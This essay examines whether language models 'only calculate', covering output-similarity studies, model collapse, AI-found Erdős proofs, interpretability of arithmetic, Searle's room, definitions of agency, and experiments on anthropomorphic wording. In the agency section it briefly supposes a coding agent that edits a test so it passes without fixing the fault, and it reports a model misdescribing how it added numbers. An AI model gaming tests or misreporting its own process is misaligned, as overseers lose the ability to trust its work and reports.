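Jiang and colleagues also tested more than 70 models to see whether they give similar answers, and report on 25 of them in detail. Each model answered each of 100 open-ended requests 50 times, with a top-p threshold of 0.9 and a temperature of 1. The researchers compared the answers using embeddings, which are lists of numbers calculated so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A similarity of 1 means that two lists point in exactly the same direction. In 79 per cent of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8.

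Different models also gave similar responses, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked to describe a collection of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen wrote identical mottos for a self-help page. Jiang and colleagues do not determine the cause, but mention shared data and training on other models' output as possibilities.

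The best-known example from Jiang's team was a request for a metaphor about time. On a two-dimensional chart, the answers seemed to form two groups, one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) dispute this description. They collected 750 answers from 15 newer models and had a language model label what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5 per cent. Other comparisons included a pickpocket, a glacier and a calligrapher. In 2,150 answers that Jiang's team had given them, a river appeared in 90.2 per cent and weaving in only 3.3 per cent.

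The models did use rare metaphors, but some of the newer models' variety came from answers that offered a list of metaphors to choose from. Among the 617 answers that gave a single metaphor, 85.1 per cent used a river.

Schaeffer and colleagues make a more damaging objection to the measurements. Answers to unrelated requests have a similarity of only about 0.1, which makes 0.8 look very high, but Jiang and colleagues themselves call this comparison only a reference for the scale. When Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, the typical similarity was already about 0.7, and between 20 and 32 per cent of the pairs were above 0.8. Much of the similarity therefore comes from answering the same question. An effect remains, because pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often.

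Neither team knows how varied human answers would be. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and a group of people might do it nearly as often as the models. To find out, Schaeffer and colleagues paid people online to answer three requests, but they suspected that most of the answers came from language models and did not use them. If they were right, the episode illustrates what Alombert fears.

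The researchers also reworded the request for a metaphor, on twelve topics. In one version they told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery, and one measure of the variety in its answers more than tripled. Under the most effective wordings, the most common idea fell from 48 per cent to about 35 per cent of the answers they could classify, although the number of different ideas did not clearly increase. This is hard to reconcile with Alombert's claim that the calculation systematically eliminates unusual expressions. Users can get more of these expressions by asking for them, but someone who just asks for a metaphor about time will probably get a comparison to a river.

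### Models trained on generated text

Alombert expects the uniformity to grow. Companies and users can publish generated text very quickly, and she thinks it will soon dominate the internet and enter the training data of later models. These models will then calculate probabilities from text that was already probable. She cites a 2024 study in *Nature* as evidence that models trained on generated material produce worse output.

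Rare expressions might disappear when language models learn from text written by other models. Suppose that an expression occurs in one of a thousand human texts and that a model reproduces it at the same rate. If the model writes a thousand new texts, there is a 37 per cent chance that none of them contains the expression. A second model that learns only from these new texts may never produce it. If engineers keep the original thousand texts, however, the expression still appears in one of two thousand, so it is rarer but later models can still learn it.

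This is why it matters whether the old data is kept. In the subtitle of *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Matthias Gerstgrasser, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues proposed accumulating real and synthetic data as a remedy. Alombert's scenario is closer to accumulation than to replacement, since old books and articles remain available alongside generated text. She can still worry about dilution, but she cannot assume that the loss will continue until only the most common expressions are left.

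The kind of generated text in the collection also matters. Engineers who trained a model on thousands of unfiltered generated advertisements would mostly be adding repetition. If they instead used a program to check generated solutions to mathematical problems and kept only the correct ones, they might add something that no human text contained.

### New proofs

Mathematics is a good test of the strong claim that models eliminate novelty, because people can check whether a proof is correct and whether anyone had published it before. Alombert herself counts a new theorem among the singular departures that move a culture forward, along with new styles of painting and new ways of cooking.

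In October 2025, Kevin Weil of OpenAI claimed that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, Thomas Bloom, who runs a website listing the problems, replied that the model had only found existing papers he had missed. This early episode supports the critics and fits Longo's description of language models as potentially a much more powerful kind of search engine.

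The claim that language models only calculate probable text doesn't describe what happened in 2026, when an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. The conjecture concerns how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems* reports that Fields Medalist Tim Gowers said he would recommend the proof to the *Annals of Mathematics* without hesitation.

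AI companies had chosen which successes to announce, so outsiders could not tell how often their models failed. Epoch AI, a research organization that measures progress in AI, therefore set up a test with fixed rules. Its *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) explains that Bloom chose 68 of the 652 unsolved problems on his site for their importance and difficulty. Five models had one attempt at each, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. They had to write a proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

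A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and the other four models solved none. Astra disproved one conjecture by finding a counterexample, which took 15 hours and cost $218. It solved three more problems in further attempts with larger budgets and different settings. All the attempts cost over $220,000 in total, and most of the problems remained unsolved.

Nobody knew a solution to any of them in August 2026, and the models had no internet access, so Astra could not have copied its answers. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 problems that people and programs had solved by 29 October. Many of those solutions came from a collection that OpenAI released that month.

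On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of results, all from an unreleased model. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. A company representative said that about half of the results had been published without full verification, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, which cites Retraction Watch, a site that tracks withdrawn research.

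Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results have a Lean version, and notes that such a version does not show that a result is new or important. OpenAI's release includes a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* describes this and other major claims as unconfirmed, and adds that the mathematicians who advised OpenAI on the release had not endorsed the findings. The number 722 is therefore a poor basis for an argument, but the five problems that Astra solved for Epoch AI are enough to refute the claim that a language model can never produce anything new.

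Each of these proofs could have been unlikely on any single attempt. If a model had a 1 per cent chance of finding a proof on each attempt, 300 independent attempts would give it a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, and a program like Lean could reject the failed attempts. Epoch AI's models also had a library of mathematical papers and software for testing ideas, so the text they submitted could be very different from what they would have written straight away.

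### What is left of invention?

The results are a particular problem for Longo, who writes that every new proof in mathematics requires new concepts and structures, and denies that language models can invent them. Either Astra invented some concepts, or he is wrong about proofs. If he is wrong, people can prove new theorems without new concepts, and mathematics is a weaker example of human invention than he thinks.

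He also says that language models cannot produce proofs by contradiction, in which a mathematician assumes the opposite of a claim and derives an absurdity. He argues that such proofs need longer chains of connections than current methods allow, but leaves open whether future methods could produce them. A chatbot can easily write out the ancient proof that the square root of 2 is irrational, which uses this method, so he presumably means proofs that are not in the training data. Epoch AI does not sort the new proofs by method, but proof by contradiction is so common in modern mathematics that some of the hundreds of results very likely use it.

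The comparison with clouds also fails here, because a cloud resembles an elephant only to somebody who sees one in it, while a proof that passes Lean's checks follows from its assumptions whether or not anyone finds it meaningful. Likewise, a counterexample disproves a conjecture even if nobody reads it. People do supply the reason for caring about the conjecture, since Erdős asked the questions and Bloom decided which were worth including.

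Longo's better examples concern this earlier stage. Astronomers chose to look at the planets from the position of the Sun, and he says they could not have derived that choice from any amount of data. Renaissance painters found a way to suggest God's infinity with a vanishing point, and he thinks their perspective helped lead to the geometry of modern science. Epoch AI's test could not show whether a model can do anything similar, because the organizers had fixed every question beforehand. The results count against Canguilhem's claim that a computer cannot invent a theorem, but they don't settle whether one could start a new branch of mathematics.

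The critics are right that a language model calculates, and its training and mathematical successes don't change that. But they are wrong to say that it always produces the most probable text or that it cannot produce anything new. Whether calculation can amount to intelligence is a separate question.

Alombert's argument is stronger when applied to everyday writing. Astra's counterexample took hours of work, and a checker rejected its failed attempts. People who ask a chatbot for a wedding speech often take the first or second draft, and no program checks whether its jokes have already appeared in many other speeches. Even mathematicians now consult these systems routinely. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, a quarter of mathematics preprints on the main online archive acknowledged using AI in August 2026, compared with 4 per cent in April. The same models can produce something unusual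 for anyone who asks and is willing to pay for it, but people who accept the most likely answer may come to write alike, as with a phone's text suggestions.

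## Does being a calculation rule out being intelligent or being an agent?

In the conversation between Alombert and colleagues, Lemoine recalls that Turing wanted to judge a machine by what it produces instead of how it works inside. Alombert answers with Simondon's example of the calculator. A schoolchild and a calculator may both add 36 and 59 to get 95, but the calculator works electronically and uses a different number system. She says that getting the same result is no evidence that the operations are the same, so we should try to understand the internal processes instead of relying on the output.

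The 1953 texts that Alombert selected for her course contain a fuller version of the example. A calculating machine at the Institut Blaise Pascal worked in binary, which a person could use only with extreme mental effort. People use decimal numbers, which would have required many more components in a large machine. Simondon concluded from this that, in general, different structures can perform the same function, each by the method that suits it. He thought the machine really calculated and could replace a person at the task. If the same principle held for intelligence, a machine could be intelligent by methods quite unlike ours. Simondon did deny that a machine is the equal of a living individual, but for reasons unrelated to the calculator example.

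### How a language model adds

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examines internal processes, as Alombert recommends. The researchers work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and they studied one of its smaller models, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a substitute for the model out of components called features, many of which respond to something a person can recognize, such as a number ending in 6. They then traced which features influenced which others, and checked the result by strengthening or suppressing features in the original model and seeing whether its output changed as they expected.

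The researchers found that the model added 36 and 59 by running two calculations in parallel, rather than by carrying a one. One calculation estimated the sum. The other dealt only with the last digits, and a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 promoted answers that end in 5. If the estimate puts the sum between 88 and 97, for example, the answer can only be 95.

When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the method children learn at school, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. In its summary of the research, Anthropic asks whether the steps a model writes are the ones it took or a plausible argument for a foregone conclusion. In this case, the model had not taken the steps it described. According to the researchers, it learned to write about sums from texts in which people explain them, but had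 to learn to do the sums without such help.

Alombert's warning is therefore justified, and it applies even to what a chatbot writes about itself. Similarly, Andler and Khamassi report that some researchers suspect "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, of only narrating reasoning while getting their answers in another way. They add that the debate was still open in late 2025.

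People also misreport how they reach their conclusions. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. People tended to pick the pair furthest to the right, but they said they chose it for its quality. Nobody concluded that the shoppers were unintelligent, and in general a false account of a process is poor evidence that the process itself was unintelligent.

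Lindsey and colleagues found the same feature active when the model had to predict the year of a journal's thirty-sixth volume, which meant adding 36 to 1959, so the model was not simply looking up the whole sum either. The blogger ht0324, reviewing the research, compares such features to memorized multiplication tables. Most adults also remember that 6 and 9 make 15 instead of counting it out.

The study used a substitute that only approximates the original model, and the researchers say their method gave them a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the requests they tried. Anthropic says its developers don't understand how models do most of the things they do. It is true that a language model "only calculates", but this doesn't explain how the model works, since it was equally true before anyone knew how the model added 36 and 59.

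### Arriving and walking

Using a different process rules out some words but not others. Someone who takes the train to Rome has arrived there but not walked there, because "arrive" describes a result and "walk" describes a way of achieving it. "Add" is like "arrive", since anything that reliably gives the sum of two numbers adds them. The critics need "intelligent" to be more like "walk", and they need to say which process it requires.

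The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra thought such questions were a waste of time. In *The Threats to Computing Science*, a talk from 1984, he said that asking whether machines can think was "about as relevant as the question of whether Submarines Can Swim". English speakers say that aeroplanes fly but not that submarines swim, and no discovery about submarines would prove those speakers wrong. But Dijkstra also complained elsewhere that programmers confused themselves by writing of programs that "want" or "know" things.

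Edsger Dijkstra compared asking whether machines can think to asking whether submarines can swim. The comparison works well when people already agree about what the machine can do. Once we know a submarine's speed and depth, it doesn't matter whether we say it swims. But someone who asks whether a chatbot understands her illness may want to know whether its advice will still be sound if her symptoms are unusual, and whether anyone is there to care about her. These questions have answers, even if we don't know them, and deciding how to use the word "think" would not provide them.

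The computer scientist Dauchet (2023), in *Une seconde révolution*, extends the comparison with flight. He points out that nobody called an aeroplane's flight artificial, because nobody thought that flying belonged to humans. In his view, intelligence is organization for solving problems, and it obeys universal laws of information whether it occurs in neurons or in silicon. If he is right, differences in material or method matter no more for intelligence than they do for flight. But nobody has laws for working out whether a program is intelligent in the way that engineers use aerodynamics to work out whether a wing will lift a given weight. Dauchet says only that science suggests such laws exist.

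### More than calculation

Bonanni (2025) makes the critics' argument in *Les êtres humains sont-ils des machines comme les autres ?*, addressed to the sociologist Franck Cochoy, who had compared refusing to credit machines with our kind of intelligence to racism and sexism. Bonanni distinguishes four senses of "intelligence": a stock of knowledge, the ability to understand, the ability to act effectively, and the ability to adapt to a milieu and live well with others in it. He says that computers calculate but do not understand, so people who call them intelligent reduce intelligence to calculation, which is only one of its components.

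By his own account, machines store information and achieve practical results, so they partly meet two of the four senses of "intelligence". They are unintelligent only if the other two, understanding and living well, are the senses that count. That view is reasonable, but he has to defend it against people who mean something else by "intelligence", and pointing out that computers calculate doesn't defend it.

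As a further reason, Bonanni says that computers work by correlation rather than causation, and can answer "how?" but never "why?". This is less convincing now that language models can operate other software. A program that has found a possible fault in a website can change only one line of code and run the site again. People also use such experiments to separate causes from correlations. Bonanni could reply that the program doesn't grasp what its experiment means, but he would then need an argument about meaning.

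The argument relies on an ambiguous premise, that intelligence is more than calculation. This is true if it means that some calculations, presumably including a pocket calculator's, are not intelligent. But the conclusion that machines lack intelligence requires the much stronger claim that no calculation could be intelligent, however it was organized. The first claim does not support the second. A poem is more than a string of letters in the sense that most strings of letters are not poems, but a printed poem still contains only letters, spaces and punctuation.

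Functionalists have a related reply. Their view, which Hilary Putnam developed in the 1960s, defines mental states by what they do rather than what they are made of. Andler and Khamassi illustrate the basic idea with a pocket calculator. When someone presses the keys marked 3, + and 5, the display shows 8. Physically, this is a sequence of electrical changes, but anyone who reads the marks as numbers can also describe it as adding 3 and 5. Both descriptions are true, and it would be odd to object that the calculator cannot be adding because it is only switching currents.

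Functionalists think "calculation" and "intelligence" may describe the same machine at different levels. A chess program defends its queen by multiplying numbers, much as a person worries about the rent through chemical signals in the brain. If the chemistry does not rule out thought in people, they argue, the calculation does not rule it out in machines.

This reply defeats the inference but does not show that any machine is intelligent. A weather program also multiplies numbers, and it does not think at any level of description. Some philosophers deny the functionalist assumption that the right organization is enough for a mind.

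### Searle's room

The American philosopher John Searle tried to show that running a program could never be enough for understanding. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he imagined himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese characters and an English rulebook. He knows no Chinese. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese, and he follows the rules to find which characters to pass back. The rules are so good that his answers look like a native speaker's. He still doesn't understand a word, although he is doing everything a computer does when it runs a program.

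Searle later reduced the argument to three premises: programs consist of rules for handling symbols by their form, which he called syntax; minds have contents, meaning that their thoughts are about something; and syntax is not enough to produce such contents. He concluded that running a program is not enough for having a mind. Canguilhem made much the same point when he remarked that meaning is a relation *to* something, while machines only relate data to one another.

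According to the systems reply, the man in the room is only one part of a system, like a computer's processor, and the whole system of man, rulebook and notes may understand Chinese even if he doesn't. Searle answered that the man could memorize the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then be the entire system, and he still wouldn't know what any of the characters meant.

A defender of the systems reply can say that the man's head now contains two systems, one that understands English and another that understands Chinese, and that the first system's ignorance of Chinese is no evidence about the second. This sounds far-fetched, but so is the idea of a man doing a language model's calculations in his head. A model with ten billion parameters performs roughly twenty billion multiplications and additions for each piece of a word. At one operation per second, a man would need more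 than 600 years to produce one piece. Our intuition about what he would understand is therefore not very reliable evidence, though Searle could fairly answer that working faster would not give the symbols a meaning.

Searle's argument supports the critics better than the comparison with a calculator does, because it gives a reason why calculation might never be enough. But it proves less than they want. Searle thought that machines could think, since he regarded brains as biological machines, and denied only that running a program is enough to make them think. His argument was also about understanding, and someone could agree that a program understands nothing and still call it intelligent because it solves difficult problems.

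### Malabou changes her mind

In *Que faire de notre cerveau ?* (2004), the French philosopher Catherine Malabou argued that the brain is plastic, meaning that experience alters its connections, and that it therefore differs from a computer with its fixed programs. In *Métamorphoses de l'intelligence* (2017), she wrote that she had been mistaken. IBM's work on chips modelled on neurons and synapses had helped convince her that plasticity could be simulated.

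Whether simulated plasticity counts as plasticity depends on what the word means. Simulating a process sometimes produces the real thing, as with addition, and sometimes does not, as with a storm. If plasticity means only that a system's structure changes with experience, a machine whose structure changes in this way has it. If it means growth in living tissue, a chip does not have it, but Malabou would then need to explain why intelligence requires living tissue.

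Her change of mind also doesn't settle the question for every machine. Companies usually keep a language model's parameters fixed while people use it, so conversations don't change them, though the software may save notes. A brain, however, changes as it is used. Critics can reasonably mention this difference, but it comes from how companies run these programs. They could change that, and we couldn't tell from the word "automaton" whether they had.

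### Performance or judgement?

Some researchers define intelligence by results rather than by process. *Universal Intelligence* (2007), by the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, defines it as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Cochoy's article uses almost the same wording, which it credits to the neuroscientist Anil Seth, and Bonanni objects to it. Stiegler similarly defined intelligence in the broad sense as accomplishing a goal, though he held that noetic intelligence involves something more.

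Legg and Hutter turned their definition into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V is the total reward the agent can expect to earn there, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the environment's complexity, measured as the length of the shortest program that could produce it. The term 2^(−K) gives simpler environments more weight, halving the weight with each additional bit of program length. Σ adds up the results for every environment that a computer could in principle produce.

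A hypothetical case with only three environments shows how this favours versatility:

| Complexity (K) | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Weighted total | | 0.5 | 0.525 |

The generalist is never better than mediocre, but its total score is higher than that of the specialist, which is perfect in one environment and useless elsewhere. Nobody can calculate a real agent's score exactly, because no program can work out K in every case, so researchers can only approximate the formula with tests.

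If Legg and Hutter are right, a calculation can be intelligent, because their formula leaves out how an agent earns its rewards. The critics can object that it also leaves out whether the rewards are worth having. Legg and Hutter build the goal into the environment, so an agent never has to decide what it should want. Bonanni complains that such definitions describe how to choose means to an end but not how to live.

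The philosopher Andler (2023), in *Intelligence artificielle, intelligence humaine*, makes this omission central. He thinks intelligence is a norm that we apply to behaviour, rather than a process or function that engineers could copy. When we call someone intelligent, we judge how well she deals with her world. This judgement is less objective than a measurement of length, but it isn't just a matter of taste. We can study memory, perception and reasoning one by one without finding intelligence among them. Andler says this is why researchers who reproduce these abilities never seem to get any closer to intelligence.

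Andler and Khamassi explain the view by distinguishing problems from situations. A problem comes with terms that define what would count as a solution, but a situation may not. A doctor who asks which drug best lowers a patient's blood pressure has a problem. If the patient is ninety, dislikes the side effects and mostly wants to attend his granddaughter's wedding, she faces a situation in which she first has to judge what matters. Simondon made a similar distinction when he wrote that a machine has questions to answer but no problems, because a real problem includes the person who faces it and may change that person. Dauchet, who disagrees with the critics on much else, also thinks that machines can help us draft pension reforms but cannot deal with the end of life for us, because the lives and deaths are our own.

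This account describes what people admire in a wise friend or a good doctor better than "more than calculation" does, but it is less clear that it excludes machines. A program could ask the patient what he cares about and suggest postponing the drug until after the wedding. Andler would say that the situation still belongs to the patient and the doctor, because the program has no life of its own in which anything matters. He concludes that only a human being can have intelligence in the human sense.

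That conclusion is close to true by definition. Andler begins his book with a story about a pregnant dolphin that signalled to a researcher that the researcher was pregnant too, before she knew it herself. He accepts the story for the sake of argument and calls the dolphin's behaviour a manifestation of animal intelligence. If dolphins can be intelligent in their own way, we can ask whether machines might be too, and the fact that machines are not human doesn't settle the question.

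Andler and Khamassi say that we normally expect a person who solves hard problems to manage easy ones, but that language models can solve hard problems and still fail at simple things. They also imagine systems that give us correct solutions we could not have found and cannot explain, and call this a "strange" intelligence. An uneven record is a good reason not to trust a program with untested tasks just because it has passed a difficult exam. It shows that the program differs from human intelligence, but not that it lacks intelligence altogether.

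### Four definitions of an agent

Whether a calculation can be an agent is a separate question, because something might act without being intelligent. Suppose a theatre's website sometimes sells the same seat twice. The manager gives a language model access to the site's code and asks it to fix the fault. The system reads the files, writes a test that reproduces the double sale, changes the payment code and runs the test again. When the test fails, it tries something else. After forty minutes it reports that the fault is gone. Companies already sell systems that work like this.

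Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* gives the usual engineering definition of an agent as anything we can regard as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. For the theatre's system, the files and test results count as perceptions, and code changes count as actions. The system is clearly an agent in this sense, but the definition also covers thermostats.

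In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), the American philosopher Daniel Dennett described predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires and acted rationally on them. A programmer who watches the theatre's system may say that it "thinks" the fault is in the payment code and will look there next. This works much better than following billions of multiplications. Dennett held that when such predictions are reliable over a wide range of cases, there is no further fact about whether the beliefs are real.

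On this view the system is an agent to a considerable degree. The strategy also works for a thermostat, which "wants" the room at twenty degrees, but we gain little from it because the mechanism is so easy to understand. Predictions about the theatre's system can fail. If a programmer assumed it wanted to fix the website, and it instead changed the test so that the test passed, the programmer would have been wrong and would predict better by assuming it wanted to pass the test. Simondon would object that all this is talk about figures in a painting, but painted figures don't do anything that we could predict.

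Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde set much stricter conditions in *Defining Agency* (2009). An agent must be an individual that maintains its own boundary with its surroundings. It must actively adjust its relation to those surroundings rather than just being pushed about by them. It must also have norms of its own, so that its actions can succeed or fail for it. Their definition fits a bacterium that swims towards sugar, because the bacterium has to keep its own body going and will die if it fails.

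The theatre's system does not meet these conditions. Technicians keep its servers running whether or not the repair works, so the software is unaffected if the website keeps selling seats twice and the theatre loses money. It is also unclear what the individual would be, since the same model may be working for thousands of other customers at the same time.

This verdict is the closest of the four to what Stiegler, Simondon and Alombert say about machines. Andler and Khamassi support it with the example of an "autonomous" submarine that recovers an object from a wreck. The submarine determines its own course, but its operator chose the mission, so its autonomy is derived from hers. Some robots come a little closer to the bacterium because they choose intermediate goals for themselves. For example, a robot that has to become unbeatable at chess may first recharge its battery. Its designers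 still set the final goal, and the robot cannot replace it with another, such as watching other people play.

Luciano Floridi, an Italian philosopher of information, argues in *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* (2023) that AI systems are agents but are not intelligent. In 2004, he and Jeff Sanders proposed three conditions for an agent: it responds to its surroundings, it can change its state without an immediate outside cause, and it can change the rules by which it does so. An ordinary thermostat fails the second condition because it reacts only to the temperature.

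The theatre's system responds to test results, continues for forty minutes after a single request and changes its approach when something fails. To someone who observes only its behaviour, it meets all three conditions. Someone who also examines the program may see fixed rules throughout, and Floridi and Sanders accept that whether something is an agent depends on which features the observer considers. Floridi thinks people have separated the ability to get things done from the need to be intelligent.

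| | Thermostat | Theatre's repair system | Bacterium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and Norvig | Agent | Agent | Agent |
| Dennett | Barely | To a considerable degree | To a small degree |
| Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde | No | No | Agent |
| Floridi | No | Agent without intelligence | Probably an agent |

The repair system looks more like an agent than the bacterium does if we ask how useful it is to attribute beliefs and desires to each, but less like one if we ask whether each has anything at stake. Both answers can be right, so we can't say whether something is an agent without first choosing a definition.

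None of the four definitions excludes a system because it calculates. Barandiaran and his colleagues exclude the repair system because it doesn't maintain itself, and a computer-controlled machine that did might meet their definition. The critics can use that definition to deny that today's systems are agents, but they would have to give up the idea that being an automaton is enough to rule out agency. Floridi's position may suit Alombert better than she would expect, because she could admit that software acts, which is hard to deny when it has just rewritten the theatre's payment code, and still deny that it understands what a theatre is.

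## Do the words change what people believe, and would other words be better?

Critics of the name say that anthropomorphic vocabulary, which describes machines in words for human mental life or action, leads people to trust machines, confide in them and defer to them. Researchers can test this by giving people the same information in different words and comparing what they think afterwards.

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough test so far. The researchers edited published articles about large language models and the recommendation systems that suggest films or products into two versions. For example, nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do" in one version, or "the mechanisms behind them" in the other. The researchers analysed the answers of 718 Americans, who each read seven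 or eight pages of one version. Before and after reading, they answered questions about who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans might lose control of it, whether it will replace workers, whether safety testing works, and whether AI is good for society.

Hou and colleagues compared the two groups using Bayes factors. A Bayes factor of 5 in favour of "no effect" means the results would be five times as likely if the wording made no difference as if it made one. When the researchers combined the results for the two technologies, 12 of the 13 outcomes favoured no effect. The exception, a question about whether AI will match human teachers, was inconclusive.

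Another 97 people read unedited articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards, they had a worse view of AI's effect on society (with a Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a change) and less confidence in safety testing. So an alarming text can change people's minds in one sitting. But even these articles made little or no difference to how much responsibility readers assigned to users and developers, or to their overall view of whether AI will replace workers. The result on loss of control was inconclusive. Since alarming articles did not clearly change these opinions, it is not surprising that changing a few verbs doesn't either.

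Both edited versions also kept the name that the critics object to, so the experiment tested only the language around it. The plain text still mentions "today's AI boom", and the questions were about AI. In a change Alombert would welcome, the plain articles on recommendation systems said that companies use the systems to influence what people buy, while the other version said that the systems themselves influence it. Readers of the plain version did not become more inclined to hold developers responsible.

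As Hou and colleagues point out, a single session cannot show what years of exposure do. Critics who blame decades of talk about intelligent machines can still be right, but nobody has yet collected the kind of evidence they need.

### Which product would you trust?

An earlier experiment looked at trust. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) invented sixteen products and arranged them in eight pairs, such as two personal assistants or two online tools for diagnosing illness. Each of the 954 participants saw an anthropomorphic description of one product in a pair and a plain description of the other, and chose between them. Some were asked which product they would trust for their own use, some which would give users better results, and some both.

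If the wording made no difference, participants would be expected to choose the anthropomorphic descriptions about half the time. For personal trust, they did so in 2,544 of 4,985 choices, or 51 per cent, which is close enough to half to be chance.

The wording may have mattered for some products. Inie and colleagues ran the experiment twice, using a different type of anthropomorphic language for each product the second time. Both times, when people chose a personal assistant for themselves, they picked the anthropomorphic description in 56 per cent of cases. With drones, they preferred the plain description the first time but had almost no preference the second time. The researchers made 32 comparisons, so one or two would probably have looked statistically significant by chance. Five did, and the result for personal assistants is the most likely to reflect a real effect because it repeated.

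The products had names like "Judy" and "IntelliTrade", so even the plain descriptions were not entirely plain. Participants also had to choose one of two products, so their choices don't show how much they trusted the one they picked. Some wrote that they distrusted both and picked the less bad one.

### More human, less trusted

People react to the name "artificial intelligence" itself. Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, showed 397 people, most of them in the United Kingdom, one of ten terms for the same sort of system. Participants rated "artificial intelligence" as more human-like than most of the other terms, including "computer program" and "automated system", and as more capable than "algorithm" and "automated system". The term used explained 14 per cent of the variation in ratings of human-likeness and 18 per cent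 of the variation in ratings of capability.

This finding is the best evidence that the critics are right about the name. But when the same participants compared the system with a human on thirteen tasks, from predicting the weather to diagnosing mental illness, the term used for the system made no significant difference.

In a second experiment, 622 people read about a system that either assigned work to an employee called Chris or evaluated his performance, and they rated their trust in it from 1 to 7. On the whole, people trusted the system more when it was called an "algorithm", a "robot" or a "sophisticated statistical model" than when it was called an "artificial intelligence". If this is generally true, a company that wants people to accept its software's decisions should consider using a drier name, as the critics advise.

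The result depended on the task, though. Of all the terms for a system, "sophisticated statistical model" got the best ratings for trust and fairness when the system evaluated Chris's work, and the worst when it assigned him work. Langer and colleagues also collected participants' answers before ChatGPT was released, when most people had no chatbot in mind.

People don't trust everyone they regard as human, so seeing a machine as human-like may not make them trust it more, although the critics tend to assume it will. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected over 12,000 responses from Americans and found 20 dominant metaphors for AI. Of the two metaphors in the title, the thief is more human, but few people would trust a thief.

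### Machine, tool or companion

For *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) made three videos, each less than five minutes long, that differed in content as well as wording. One explained how language models generate text, one described the tasks they are good for, and one presented them as possible companions with intentions of their own. In November 2024, 470 Americans watched one of the videos or none, then rated from 1 to 7 how much they thought language models had each of 40 mental capacities.

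| Average rating (1 to 7) | Companion video | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 capacities | 2.76 | 2.40 |
| Cognitive, such as remembering | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional, such as having intentions | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological, such as feeling tired | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The companion video raised ratings of cognitive and emotional capacities by about half a point, and Chen and colleagues found a similar effect in new participants nine months later. The other two videos did not lower the ratings, and people who had just watched the one explaining the machinery gave about the same ratings as people who had watched nothing. So a company can strengthen people's belief that its product has a mind by promoting it as a friend, but critics may not be able to weaken that belief by calling it a machine.

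Viewers of the companion video also trusted the output of language models less than viewers of the tool video did, with average ratings of 4.31 and 4.77. This fits Langer's finding that people can see a system as more human and trust it less.

In the second study, 604 people answered factual questions with the help of a fictitious language model called Theta. Some of Theta's answers were wrong, and some were self-contradictory, such as one in which divers could visit a sunken city but the authorities had banned diving there. Participants gave the same answer as Theta about three-quarters of the time, whichever video they had seen. They relied on Theta less when its answers were contradictory, and viewers of the machine video relied on it least, agreeing with 57 per cent of those answers, compared with an average of 62 per cent for all participants.

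This is encouraging for critics who want the public to think of these systems as machines. But the viewers had watched a short lesson on how language models work, and nobody knows whether the word "machine" alone would have made them more careful.

Language can also change how people assign credit. In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein and colleagues, 2020), participants read about an artwork made with AI and divided responsibility and money among those involved. Those who saw the system as more human-like gave it more of the responsibility, as the researchers expected. The researchers then described the system as either a tool or an agent, and the description affected both how human it seemed and how people treated the artist and the technicians. An artist whose fee depends on other people's opinions therefore has a practical reason to care how the system is described.

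### What the chatbot does

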